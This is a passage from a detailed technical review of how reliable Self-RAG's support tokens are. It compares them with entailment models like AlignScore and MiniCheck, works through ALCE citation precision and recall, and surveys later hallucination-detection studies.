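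If each set had 40 samples, the support tokens were correct on 36 PopQA answers and 34 biographies. The 95% intervals for accuracy are about 77% to 96% for PopQA and 71% to 93% for the biographies. The difference could easily be due to chance.

On PopQA, the support tokens may have agreed with the annotators no better than a fixed label would. The annotators found at least 92.5% of the answers supported, so labeling every answer "fully supported" would have matched their judgments at least 92.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the tokens. This comparison is valid only if both percentages cover the same answers, which is uncertain because of the sample-size problem. Either way, the sample has so few unsupported answers that 90% agreement is weak evidence that the tokens distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

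For biographies, the 70% is more useful to a reader than the 85%. Suppose a reader rejected every biography with an "irrelevant" or "no support" token and trusted the rest. The annotators found three in ten of those remaining biographies implausible or not fully supported. Some of these may have had a "partially supported" token, which the researchers' filter did not exclude. Others, like Sergei Bodrov's, had correct tokens but also contained unsupported sentences with no token.

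Agreement was probably higher because the annotators could see the tokens they were judging. They also judged finished answers, which the software had selected partly for high relevance and support scores, so the sample probably contained mostly favourable tokens. Asai and colleagues print four of the annotated answers, and every support token in them is "fully supported". Such a sample can show roughly how often a favourable token is right, but it has too few unfavourable tokens to show what share of unsupported sentences the generator identifies.

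By the earlier arithmetic, the critic could have agreed with people on at most 85.2% of relevance labels, yet the generator that learned from it agreed on 95% and 90%. One likely reason is that the software favours candidates with clearly relevant passages. Questions about a single named subject are also easier to judge than the open-ended requests in much of the training data. A model can also become more accurate than the labels it learned from, provided the errors in them are random.

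### How labelling errors become systematic

If the critic mislabels one in five passages of a certain kind at random, the generator is still trained on the right label four times out of five. It learns that this label is the most probable and can output it every time. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out this way. If the critic usually accepts passages about a different work with a similar title, the generator will learn to accept them too, which may be what went wrong with *The Lie*.

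The way Asai and colleagues built the generator's training data could have caused systematic errors in several ways. They describe the procedure but didn't test how it affected token accuracy. In their training experiments, they varied the amount of data or removed the retriever or the critic, and measured answer accuracy and citation quality. The effects described below are therefore inferred from the procedure, except for the labels in the printed examples.

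The generator learned its support tokens from existing answers, most of which were presumably correct. When a passage fails to support a correct answer, it usually covers something else or leaves out a detail. At run time, the generator also writes false sentences that closely follow a passage but change one name or date. Its training data included few such sentences labeled "no support", so it may have learned to judge support by shared words and topic, which would lead it to mark these false sentences as supported.

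Short answers could strengthen that tendency. One printed training example asks when the seventh season of *The Walking Dead* came out, and the whole answer is "October 23, 2016". The passage contains the date, and the critic correctly labelled the answer "fully supported". But a model could learn to give that label just by finding the same date in the passage, which fails when the passage connects the date with a different event.

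During training, the retriever's query included the existing answer, so in the *Walking Dead* example it contained the correct date. At run time, the retriever has only the request and the preceding text to search with, so it will more often return a passage that is about the right subject but lacks the required fact. The generator was trained on fewer of these passages, and they are the ones with which it is most likely to add a detail from memory.

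The software's preference for passages that the critic had labelled relevant and at least partly supportive probably did the most to multiply the critic's errors. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, the maximum in Self-RAG's training, and none of them supports the sentence. If the critic wrongly accepts 5% of unsupportive passages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is:

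1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

As an invented example, suppose that 700 of 1,000 training sentences have a supportive passage that the critic labels correctly and the software picks. The other 300 would contribute about 120 false labels, so about 15% of the favourable labels in the training data (120 of 820) would be wrong, even though the critic accepts only 5% of unsupportive passages. Errors on similar passages are probably not fully independent, which would make the increase smaller. But the rule can only raise the share of false favourable labels above what a random choice of passage would give, because it selects favourable labels whether or not they are correct.

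One of the printed training examples looks like a case of this. The request is for a situation that requires delegating tasks. A sentence in the answer lists the tasks for an event, including writing a guest list, sending invitations and booking a venue. The passage inserted before it defines delegation as assigning responsibility to another person and, as printed, doesn't mention events. The critic labelled the sentence "partially supported", perhaps because both texts are about delegation, but a strict reader would choose "no support". The selection rule accepted partial support, so the generous label also made the passage eligible for the training data.

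Another sentence in the same answer follows a passage that the critic labelled "irrelevant", and it lacks any support token. This matches the body of the paper, where the critic judges support only for relevant passages, but in the appendix it judges support for every retrieved passage. If the training data generally followed the printed example, the passages least likely to support a sentence never received a "no support" label, and the generator had fewer chances to learn when to emit that token. The printed training examples contain two "full support" tokens, three "partial support" tokens and none for "no support". These few chosen examples are weak evidence about all 145,619, but a count of the labels in the full dataset would show how rare "no support" was.

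To test whether the existing answers used in training are the problem, a researcher could have people judge the generator's support tokens on two sets of sentences, one held out from the training data and one written by the generator, with passages retrieved in the same way for both. Clearly lower token accuracy on the generator's own sentences would point to the training answers as a cause. To test the other two explanations, the researcher could retrain the generator once with passages retrieved from the request alone, and once with a passage chosen at random from those retrieved, and check whether false endorsements become rarer.

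## How support tokens compare with entailment models

The human check by Asai and colleagues included too few unsupported answers to show whether support tokens separate supported sentences from unsupported ones. A year later, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported a larger test in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They compared SynCheck, their detector of unsupported sentences, with several existing methods, including Self-RAG's support token, which they called CriticTok. On average, CriticTok performed well below two entailment models, and on some tasks it was no better than chance.

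Each method was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen supported sentence higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that rated every sentence the same would get 0.5, however many of the sentences were supported.

### The six tasks and their labels

Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct wrote the sentences, not Self-RAG. Three of the six tasks come from RAGTruth, a 2024 dataset in which people marked the words in model answers that contradict the source or have no basis in it. The other three are sets of biographies.

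| Task | What the model wrote, and from what | Sentences judged (Llama / Mistral) | Share labelled supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | answers to web-search questions, from retrieved passages | 1,453 / 882 | 91% / 92% |
| Summarisation | summaries of news articles | 692 / 838 | 91% / 87% |
| Data-to-text | descriptions of businesses, from structured Yelp data | 940 / 1,269 | 81% / 83% |
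| Ordinary biographies | lives of people in FActScore, an existing benchmark | 1,770 / 1,629 | 74% / 83% |
| Famous people | lives of up to 100 celebrities and historical figures, from ten Wikipedia paragraphs each | 405 / 227 | 57% / 79% |
| Famous people, swapped | the same, but from paragraphs about someone else with the names replaced | 349 / 214 | 54% / 55% |

For the RAGTruth tasks, Wu and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if any part of it was marked as unsupported. This matches the strict rule, which counts partial support as unsupported.

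The biographies had no human labels. One model split each biography into self-contained statements, and a large NLI model judged whether the source entailed each one. For every statement that failed, the software found the biography sentence that shared the most words with it and labelled that sentence unsupported. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample and found that the software generally matched statements to the right sentences.

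To get a score from the support token, they gave a Self-RAG model the request, the retrieved material, a "relevant" token and the sentence to be judged. They then read the probabilities of the three support values:

CriticTok = p(fully) / (p(partially) + p(no support))

These odds rank sentences in the same order as the share, p(fully) divided by the sum of all three probabilities, so both would give the same AUROC.

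The comparison used two entailment models, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Both score how well a source text supports a statement, and neither helps write the answer.

### AUROC by task

Each cell gives the result for Llama's sentences first and Mistral's second.

| Task | Support token | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.506 / 0.588 | 0.772 / 0.875 | 0.788 / 0.824 |
| Summarisation | 0.534 / 0.578 | 0.768 / 0.829 | 0.778 / 0.874 |
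| Data-to-text | 0.604 / 0.529 | 0.679 / 0.731 | 0.813 / 0.832 |
| Ordinary biographies | 0.565 / 0.564 | 0.791 / 0.804 | 0.736 / 0.761 |
| Famous people | 0.767 / 0.870 | 0.897 / 0.956 | 0.833 / 0.852 |
| Famous people, swapped | 0.784 / 0.838 | 0.886 / 0.871 | 0.869 / 0.880 |
| Average | 0.627 / 0.661 | 0.799 / 0.844 | 0.803 / 0.837 |

The support token scored lower than AlignScore in all twelve comparisons and lower than MiniCheck in eleven. It scored higher than MiniCheck only on Mistral's biographies of famous people (0.870 against 0.852), a set with only about 47 unsupported sentences.

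On RAGTruth, the token's results range from 0.506 to 0.604. Some of these estimates are rough because the sets contain few unsupported sentences, about 135 in Llama's answers and 59 in its summaries. The 95% intervals for those two sets are about 0.46 to 0.56 and 0.46 to 0.61, using a standard approximation that treats sentences as independent. Both results are consistent with chance, as is the 0.529 for Mistral's business descriptions. In the other three RAGTruth comparisons, the token was probably slightly better than chance.

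Wu and colleagues also tried a much cruder signal, borrowed from a retrieval system called FLARE. It is the probability the model gave to the least likely token in the sentence it wrote, and it involves no judgement of support. It averaged 0.618 and 0.622, just below the support token, but did better than the support token on ordinary biographies for both models (0.649 and 0.690).

The problem is probably Self-RAG's training data rather than Llama 2. The comparison included a Llama 2 13B model from the RAGTruth paper, trained on that paper's annotations. On Llama's sentences it scored 0.734 for question answering, 0.688 for summaries and 0.842 for business descriptions, so this family of models can evidently learn to find these errors from examples. But the trained model did not learn a general skill, since it scored only 0.552 to 0.660 on the biographies.

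A low AUROC is compatible with the 85% to 90% agreement in the 2023 human check, because agreement can be high when most of the text is supported.

### Why the token did better on famous people

The choice of labels can't explain the token's high scores on famous people, because the same NLI model labelled all three biography sets and the token scored only about 0.56 on ordinary biographies. Short sources don't explain them either, since the sources for famous people average 35 to 38 sentences, twice as many as for question answering.

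The type of error is a more likely cause. Wu and colleagues designed the two famous-person sets to induce models to write from memory, and language models have memorized a great deal about people like Albert Einstein and Taylor Swift. If Einstein's name has replaced a footballer's in the source, a sentence about relativity written from memory has almost nothing in common with that source, so the error is easy to detect even though it is serious.

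Errors in RAGTruth can be much smaller. In one summary that Wu and colleagues print, a couple claim that their marriage works because of shared values and love for each other. The news article reports only that the wife discusses in an interview what makes the marriage work. The summary's sentence shares its topic and most of its content with the article, and only the reasons are invented. A generator that had learned to judge support by shared words and topic, as Self-RAG's training data may have encouraged, would detect the larger errors but miss small ones like this.

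This would also explain the weak result on ordinary biographies if models know less about obscure people and so stay closer to the source, making errors such as a wrong date or an added birthplace. Testing this conjecture would require sorting the unsupported sentences in each set by type and computing the token's AUROC for each type.

The swapped sources do offer some evidence in the token's favour. A sentence about Einstein's Nobel Prize is true, but a doctored source about a footballer doesn't support it. A generator that judged by its own knowledge would rate such sentences highly, and its AUROC would suffer. Scores of 0.784 and 0.838 suggest that the token really does depend on the source. GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to pick out the unfaithful passages in each biography, got only 0.506 and 0.431 on these sets, and may have relied on what it knew about the people. (It was also at a disadvantage,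 because a method that only marks passages can't rank sentences as finely as one that gives a score.)

### Whether the result applies to Self-RAG's own sentences

Self-RAG normally assigns support tokens to its own text, but Wu and colleagues had it judge other models' text, and it isn't obvious which task is harder. Self-RAG's sentences tend to be short and close to the passage, so the faithful ones may be easier to recognise than Llama 2 Chat's longer, more conversational sentences. But Self-RAG uses the same weights to write a sentence and to judge it, so when it misreads a passage, as it did with *The Lie*, the misreading may affect both. When it judges another model's sentence, it hasn't already written one based on that misreading.

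Self-RAG's generator learned its support tokens from existing answers that it had not written, so it was trained to assess other people's text.

The input format is a more serious objection. At run time Self-RAG compares a sentence with one passage, but in this test it apparently received all of the retrieved material at once, up to about 52 sentences on average for the ordinary biographies. That probably fits within the 2,048 tokens that Asai and colleagues allowed when training the 7B model (1,524 for the 13B), but finding the relevant lines among ten paragraphs is a different task from checking a single paragraph. The "relevant" token was also fixed in advance, whereas Self-RAG normally predicts it. If this raised every sentence's support score equally, it did not affect the result, because AUROC depends only on how the sentences are ranked. Each sentence was also given without the ones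 before it, so it could be unclear what a pronoun referred to, but when Wu and colleagues included the earlier text, the support token did slightly worse.

AlignScore and MiniCheck also had to process the full source, and they performed far better than the support token. A user choosing a checker for long sources can therefore rely on this comparison, but it is weaker evidence of how the token performs in the conditions it was designed for.

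Wu and colleagues' score gave "partially supported" no credit, while Self-RAG's formula gives it half credit. This difference can reverse a ranking.

| | Faithful paraphrase | Sentence with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| p(fully), p(partially), p(no support) | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 |
| Score used by Wu and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Self-RAG's own score | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Giving "partially supported" no credit is the natural choice here, since the labels treat a partly supported sentence as unsupported. But GPT-4's labelling prompt reserved "fully supported" for near copies of the evidence. If the generator learned to do the same, it will mark many faithful paraphrases "partially supported", and half credit would then rank them more fairly. To match the entailment models, half credit would have to raise the token's RAGTruth average from about 0.55 to at least 0.74. Anyone who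 reruns the test could check this with little extra work by computing both scores from the same probabilities.

The last objection is that an NLI model supplied the biography labels. AlignScore and MiniCheck are closely related to that model and may share its mistakes, which would make them look better than they are. Averaging the results separately for each type of label shows whether this explains the gap.

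| | Support token | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (RAGTruth), Llama | 0.548 | 0.740 | 0.793 |
| Human labels (RAGTruth), Mistral | 0.565 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| NLI labels (biographies), Llama | 0.705 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| NLI labels (biographies), Mistral | 0.757 | 0.877 | 0.831 |

The support token trails the entailment models by 0.19 to 0.28 on the human labels and by 0.07 to 0.15 on the NLI labels. The gap is larger on the human labels, so the NLI labels didn't create it.

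For Self-RAG's own sentences, the main direct evidence is still the 50-sample human check, which gives agreement rates but no AUROC. A proper test would record the token probabilities from Self-RAG's normal operation, have people label the sentences without seeing the tokens, and run AlignScore and MiniCheck on the same pairs of sentence and passage. A sample of 100 unsupported and 300 supported sentences would be enough to distinguish an AUROC near 0.65 from one of 0.8, since the margin of error at 0.65 would be about 0.06. Most of the work would be finding 100 unsupported sentences.

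### Where entailment models fail

An AUROC of 0.8 is much better than 0.63, but still too low to accept a sentence as supported without a human check. The table below converts AUROC into false alarms, assuming that scores for supported and unsupported sentences follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| AUROC | False alarms when catching 80% of unsupported sentences | False alarms when catching 95% |
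|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 65% of supported sentences | 88% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 68% |

Even with the better score, a user would have to reread about two thirds of the supported sentences to catch 95% of the unsupported ones.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, found this problem with a different set of detectors. He combined text-embedding similarity, the output of an NLI model, and word overlap, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of unsupported responses. There were no false alarms when he created the errors by pairing a document with the answer to a different question, but the false-alarm rate on 300 RAGTruth responses was 87.7%.

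Wu and colleagues' swapped biographies and their RAGTruth tasks show a similar contrast. Text from another source is easy to spot, so a checker validated only on swapped answers may do badly on the errors that models actually make.

Sinha also tested the NLI signal alone on HaluEval, a set of ChatGPT answers with errors, where it flagged every correct answer. An ensemble of two NLI models flagged 57% of correct answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7%, but it caught 67% of the errors rather than 95%. Sinha estimated that embeddings would still flag about 78% of correct answers at that lower catch rate, so the different thresholds don't fully explain GPT-4o-mini's lower rate.

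Sinha's conclusion that these methods fail in principle goes further than the evidence. The study is a single researcher's preprint, and he didn't test AlignScore or MiniCheck, which had ranked RAGTruth sentences reasonably well. He also treats the errors in HaluEval as real ones, which is doubtful. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that HaluEval's creators prompted ChatGPT to produce wrong answers. They trained a Mistral 7B detector on HaluEval and it reached an F1 score of 0.996, so a model that had seen similar errors could detect them. (F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The same method reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering set.

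Other recent results for entailment models are mixed. In *RAGognizer* (2026), the 7B version of MiniCheck judged whole responses with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83 on four question-answering datasets, averaging 0.75. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.584 for a generic NLI check over 600 responses, below the 0.688 that models achieved by rating their own confidence. The NLI scores averaged about 0.9 and varied too little to rank the responses well. The *HalluScan* sample is small, and one of its three domains has only five positive cases among 200 responses, but both papers' results suggest that an entailment model's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another.

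Length is another weakness. RAGTruth's question-answering sources average about 1,300 characters and never exceed 2,800, much less than many current systems retrieve. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ with sources averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. They compared detectors on short and long sources, and these were the F1 scores for three of them:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
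|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers by NLI | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on labelled examples | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

All six detectors tested had lower F1 scores on the long sources. F1 also depends on how common errors are in each group, so differences in error rates may explain part of the drop. AlignScore and MiniCheck were not among the six, and their lead over the support token may be smaller on documents of this length. An auditor checking Self-RAG can avoid long sources by giving the entailment model only the passage that the token refers to.

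### How far to trust the labels

RAGTruth is a useful reference because models produced its errors naturally and people marked them, but annotators can miss some. One RAGTruth question asks how Republicans allocate delegates in their presidential primaries. According to the passages, some states give all their delegates to the winner and others divide them in proportion to the vote. Llama answered that Republicans use a proportional method, which the passages support for only some states. Wu and colleagues report that SynCheck found every unfaithful sentence in their printed examples, but it gave this one a favourable score of 0.849, so the annotators had apparently left it unmarked.

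Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happened in their own project. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes on a sentence. Their long sources probably made annotation harder than it was for RAGTruth.

Random mistakes in the labels can't explain the support token's poor results. If a is the share of wrong labels among sentences marked supported, and b the share among those marked unsupported, then:

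measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a is 5% and b is 25%, AlignScore's 0.772 on Llama's answers would correspond to a true value of about 0.89, and the token's 0.506 to 0.509. Mislabelling of this kind moves every method's score towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so correcting it would widen the gap between the two.

Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous, because a method that makes the same mistakes is scored as correct. On TRIVIA+, a language-model judge given a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.692 against human labels, but 0.929 against labels from another language-model judge. Scores on the biographies labelled by an NLI model may be inflated in the same way, which is a reason to discount AlignScore's results of 0.9 and above on some of them. The same doubt applies to citation metrics that use an NLI model to determine support.

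Many researchers now use a large language model to produce reference labels. How often these labels agree with those of RAGTruth's annotators depends on the model, the prompt and the set of answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the question-answering responses, it flagged 86% of those the annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 48% of the responses it flagged. Some of the others may be false alarms, and some may be errors the annotators missed, like the one about delegates.

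A newer judge agreed with the annotators more often. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label answers by Qwen3-8B, a model that RAGTruth doesn't cover. They first tested the judge on 450 responses by Llama 2 7B that people had already annotated. It matched the annotators on 82% of them, with an F1 of 0.83 and a kappa of 0.64. That is a respectable result, since chance alone would produce agreement on about half the responses, but the judge and the annotators still disagreed on about 80.

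The figure also covers whole responses. A judge and an annotator can agree that a ten-sentence answer contains an error but identify different sentences as wrong, so agreement on single sentences, which is what matters for support tokens, could be lower. In an audit of support tokens, a judge of this quality is most useful for deciding which sentences human readers check first. They can start with the sentences on which the judge, an entailment model and the token differ. They should still read a random sample of the rest, since all three may have learned to overlook the same small additions.

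## What citation precision and recall show about support tokens

In 2023, Asai and colleagues ran one larger test of whether Self-RAG's sentences were supported, although it scored citations rather than the tokens. They used ALCE, a benchmark that automatically checks whether the passages a model cites support what it wrote. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts nine studies that reused it as a benchmark, and only one other benchmark that researchers had used more than once.

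Self-RAG cites the passage that the generator used to write each segment. ALCE therefore checks much the same sentence-passage pairs as the support token does, but it uses a separate NLI model.

### How ALCE scores a citation

Gao and colleagues split each answer into sentences and use an NLI model called TRUE to check whether the cited text entails each one. The model's output, φ(text, sentence), is 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise.

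A sentence's citation recall is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, sentence) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Citation precision is a score for a single citation. A citation c on sentence s is "irrelevant" if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other citations on s, s) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. ALCE averages recall over the sentences in an answer and precision over the citations.

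Here is an invented answer with three sentences and four citations. Passage 1 says that alpacas are smaller than llamas and that breeders keep them for their fibre. Passage 2 is about trekking with llamas. Passage 3 says that alpacas live in herds.

| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpacas are smaller than llamas. (cites 1) | 1 | passage 1: 1 |
| Breeders keep alpacas for their fibre. (cites 1 and 2) | 1 | passage 1: 1; passage 2: 0 |
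| Alpacas live in herds and can reach the age of 20. (cites 3) | 0 | passage 3: 0 |
| Average | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |

The last sentence scores 0 because of one unsupported detail, so ALCE is as strict about partial support as the audit described earlier. If the model had left that sentence uncited, recall would still be 67%, but precision would rise to two out of three because uncited sentences don't count toward precision. If a sentence has exactly one citation, its precision and recall are always the same.

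### Self-RAG's scores on ASQA

ASQA, one of the three datasets in ALCE, contains ambiguous questions that need several short answers. For example, "When did the United States break away from England?" could refer to the declaration of independence in 1776 or the peace treaty of 1783. Asai and colleagues gave every system with retrieval the same five passages per question. The last column shows the share of reference answers that appeared in the text.

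| System, with retrieval | Citation precision | Citation recall | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 30.0 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 | 31.7 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 19.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned without reflection tokens | 5.0 | 7.5 | 31.0 |

Recall matters more than precision for interpreting support tokens. By this measure, the cited passages did not support 32% of the 7B model's sentences and 29% of the 13B model's.

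Asai and colleagues emphasise that Self-RAG beat ChatGPT on precision, which they describe as measuring whether the cited evidence fully supports a claim. That description fits ALCE's definition of recall better, and ChatGPT's recall was five points higher than that of the 13B Self-RAG model. Self-RAG's precision and recall are about a point apart, as expected if nearly every sentence had a single citation. ChatGPT's prompt allowed up to three citations per sentence, and each unnecessary one lowered its precision.

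Even Self-RAG's lead over ChatGPT in citation precision is uncertain. When Gao and colleagues ran ChatGPT on ASQA, its precision was 72.5, higher than that of either Self-RAG model. Their prompt contained two worked examples, while Asai and colleagues used none, but Gao and colleagues still measured 73.4 without examples. The two teams also set different limits on answer length, which may have contributed to the difference between their ChatGPT scores.

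The fine-tuned Llama 2 was trained on the same questions and answers as Self-RAG, but without the passages or tokens. Most of the gap of about 60 points between them probably comes from missing citations rather than from the tokens. An uncited sentence has a recall of 0 even if the model copied it word for word from a passage. The fine-tuned model had to follow a written instruction to cite, whereas Self-RAG's procedure ties each retrieved passage to a segment. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in the original LLaMA models, which could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong one or none.

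They also fine-tuned a small question-answering model on ASQA and had software attach the best-matching passage to each sentence afterwards. The model's recall of 58.1 and precision of 58.0 suggest how much automatic citation can achieve without reflection tokens. The comparison with Self-RAG isn't exact, because the software could choose from 100 passages, but these scores are far closer to Self-RAG's than to the fine-tuned Llama's. *CiteEval* (2025) recommends scoring citations in two ways, one that penalizes uncited statements and one that focuses on cited statements. The second would have shown how faithful the fine-tuned Llama was when it cited something.

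### From citation recall to false endorsements

Citation recall measures how well the cited passages support the generated text, so it doesn't by itself show how accurate the model's support tokens are. Relating recall to token accuracy requires the share of sentences that the generator labelled "fully supported", which Asai and colleagues did not report for ASQA.

Call that share F and the citation recall R. The correct endorsements can't exceed R, because only that share of sentences has full support. The false endorsements, as a share of all sentences, therefore lie between two limits:

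- at least F − R, or 0 if F is smaller than R
- at most F or 1 − R, whichever is smaller

Dividing by F gives the share of "fully supported" tokens that are wrong. With an invented recall of 70%, the limits are:

| Sentences labelled "fully supported" | Least share of those labels that is wrong | Greatest share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26% | 32% |
| 80% | 13% | 38% |
| 60% | 0% | 50% |

If the generator marks nearly every statement as "supported", citation recall almost determines how often those tokens are wrong. If it marks only 60% of statements, the same recall could occur whether the tokens are always right or wrong half the time.

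If the 13B model endorsed more than 71.3% of its sentences on ASQA, some of those endorsements would be false by ALCE's standard. If it endorsed 90%, at least 21% of the endorsements would be false. Anyone who reruns the model can find the actual share by counting the tokens in the saved output, without annotators. Comparing each token with TRUE's output for the same sentence would give an estimate of how many endorsements are false, instead of only limits.

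That estimate would include TRUE's mistakes. Gao and colleagues had annotators judge citations for three systems on samples from ASQA and from ELI5, a set of "why" and "how" questions from Reddit. TRUE matched the annotators on 85.1% of the recall judgements, with a kappa of 0.70. Its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so its averages were much closer to the annotators' than its individual judgements were. ChatGPT's recall on ASQA was 75.3% by TRUE's judgements and 74.7% by the annotators'. Averages this close are good enough for the limits above. But a support token that always agreed with the annotators would have matched TRUE on only 85.1% of the sentences, so TRUE can't establish whether a particular token is right.

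TRUE did worse on precision, with 77.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.53. It can't detect partial support, so it rejects some citations that support only part of a sentence. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. This lowers precision scores more for ChatGPT, which could combine several passages, than for Self-RAG, which mostly cites one.

### Later checks of the metric

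The 2023 averages may not be as close on other material. *TracSum* (2025) applied TRUE to summaries of medical papers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones (Spearman's rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 means identical rankings). In one published example, the human annotator accepted a claim because the reference contains the words "533 patients", but TRUE rejected it. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, did not test TRUE, but another NLI model they tested had an AUROC of 0.90 on one set of human-labelled answers and 0.53 on another. They recommend validating a metric on the dataset where it will be used.

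Some researchers now replace the NLI model with a large language model, as the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes, or score each atomic claim in a sentence separately. Human checks of these newer judges have had mixed results. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), researchers scored 200 statements without seeing the scores from their judge, Qwen3-80B. The researchers and the model gave the same citation F1, which combines precision and recall, to 81.0% of the statements, with a kappa of 0.71.

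*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports lower agreement. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims, and the language-model judge agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected. If the judge rejected a claim that the researchers accepted in the other 15%, its figure for citation recall would have been about 22 points too high. An auditor who used such a judge would overestimate R and set the lower limit on false endorsements too low by the same amount.

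### What happens when the support score counts for more

Asai and colleagues also varied the weight given to the support score when ranking candidate sentences. For the 7B model on ASQA, a higher weight raised citation precision but lowered MAUVE, which compares generated text with human-written answers as a measure of fluency. They explain that longer, more fluent answers often contain more claims without full support. In another experiment, removing only the support score from beam search worsened results on ASQA. That test used only 150 ASQA questions and a version of the model trained on 50,000 examples, about a third of the full set, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

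These two experiments are better evidence for the tokens than the citation scores are, because they change how the support score is used without changing the model. If the score had no relation to support, giving it more weight should not have improved citation precision.

Some of the improvement could come from copying, though. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returns the first two sentences of the top passage and cites that passage. Its citation precision and recall were both 98.7, and its MAUVE was about the same as ChatGPT's, but its text contained only 18.9% of the reference answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. The support score may likewise reward closeness to the passage more than accuracy in detail, and choosing the closest candidate would raise citation precision whether or not the score tracks accuracy. Self-RAG's answers were also less complete than ChatGPT's. At 7B,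 they were slightly less complete than those of the Llama 2 model fine-tuned without the tokens.

Even without copying, a score can be useful for ranking when the labels are unreliable. Suppose the software has two candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the higher support score. Let p be the share of candidates that have full support, and A the score's AUROC among candidates for the same question. If the two candidates are independent, the share of chosen sentences with full support is:

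p² + 2p(1 − p) × A

With p = 0.60 and A = 0.65, the result is 67%. A score only modestly better than chance adds seven percentage points, and a choice among five candidates would usually add more. But suppose the generator also labels every candidate "fully supported", with probabilities ranging from 0.70 to 0.95. The ranking still works, because it depends only on which probability is higher. The labels are the same for every sentence, so they don't help the reader tell which sentences are supported, and they are wrong for a third of the chosen sentences.

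Gao and colleagues also used an imperfect judge to select answers. They sampled four ChatGPT answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall according to TRUE. On the ASQA answers that people also checked, recall rose by 8.6 points according to TRUE but only 4.6 according to the annotators. Part of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that TRUE scored too highly. Self-RAG selects by its own support score, so its ASQA results are less exposed to this problem. They could still be somewhat inflated if the score and TRUE both overestimate support for sentences that closely resemble the passage. The human check of Self-RAG covered PopQA and biographies, so it can't rule this out for ASQA.

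### Correct answers missing from the passage

In 2023, Asai and colleagues also tested how much the generator relies on its passages. They took the PopQA and TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly and checked whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. The answer was missing in 2% of cases for Self-RAG 7B and in 15% to 20% for two Alpaca models and Llama 2 Chat 13B, so the other models must have supplied more of their correct answers from memory.

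This is good evidence that Self-RAG draws its short answers from the passages, so a favourable token on a correct answer is more likely to be right. It doesn't show that the token distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because the check left out every wrong answer. A search for matching words would also have passed the wrong answer about *The Lie*, since the retrieved passage contains the name Sam Harris.

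### Citation results since 2023

Self-RAG's citation scores on ASQA are also results on familiar ground. Its training data included 3,897 ASQA examples, while the listed sources did not include ELI5. *FineRef* (2026) gives citation F1 scores for both datasets:

| | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 67.3 | 27.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.1 | 50.5 |

Self-RAG's ASQA figure matches its 2023 precision and recall combined, so it is probably copied from the old result and not from a new run. ELI5 questions are harder for both systems, but Self-RAG's score is 40 points lower on ELI5 than on ASQA, while ChatGPT's is 23 points lower. If Self-RAG's precision and recall are again nearly equal, its recall on ELI5 is about 28%. Then, even if the generator had labelled only half of its sentences "fully supported", at least 45% of those labels would be wrong by ALCE's standard. The tokens could be more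 accurate than this if the true share of favourable labels is lower than half, but someone who uses Self-RAG for open-ended questions shouldn't assume that the ASQA results apply.

Newer models of the same size also write better answers. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025), Self-RAG 7B scored 29.9 on a combined measure of answer quality on ASQA and an ordinary Mistral 7B scored 33.7, both with five passages. That comparison did not cover citations.

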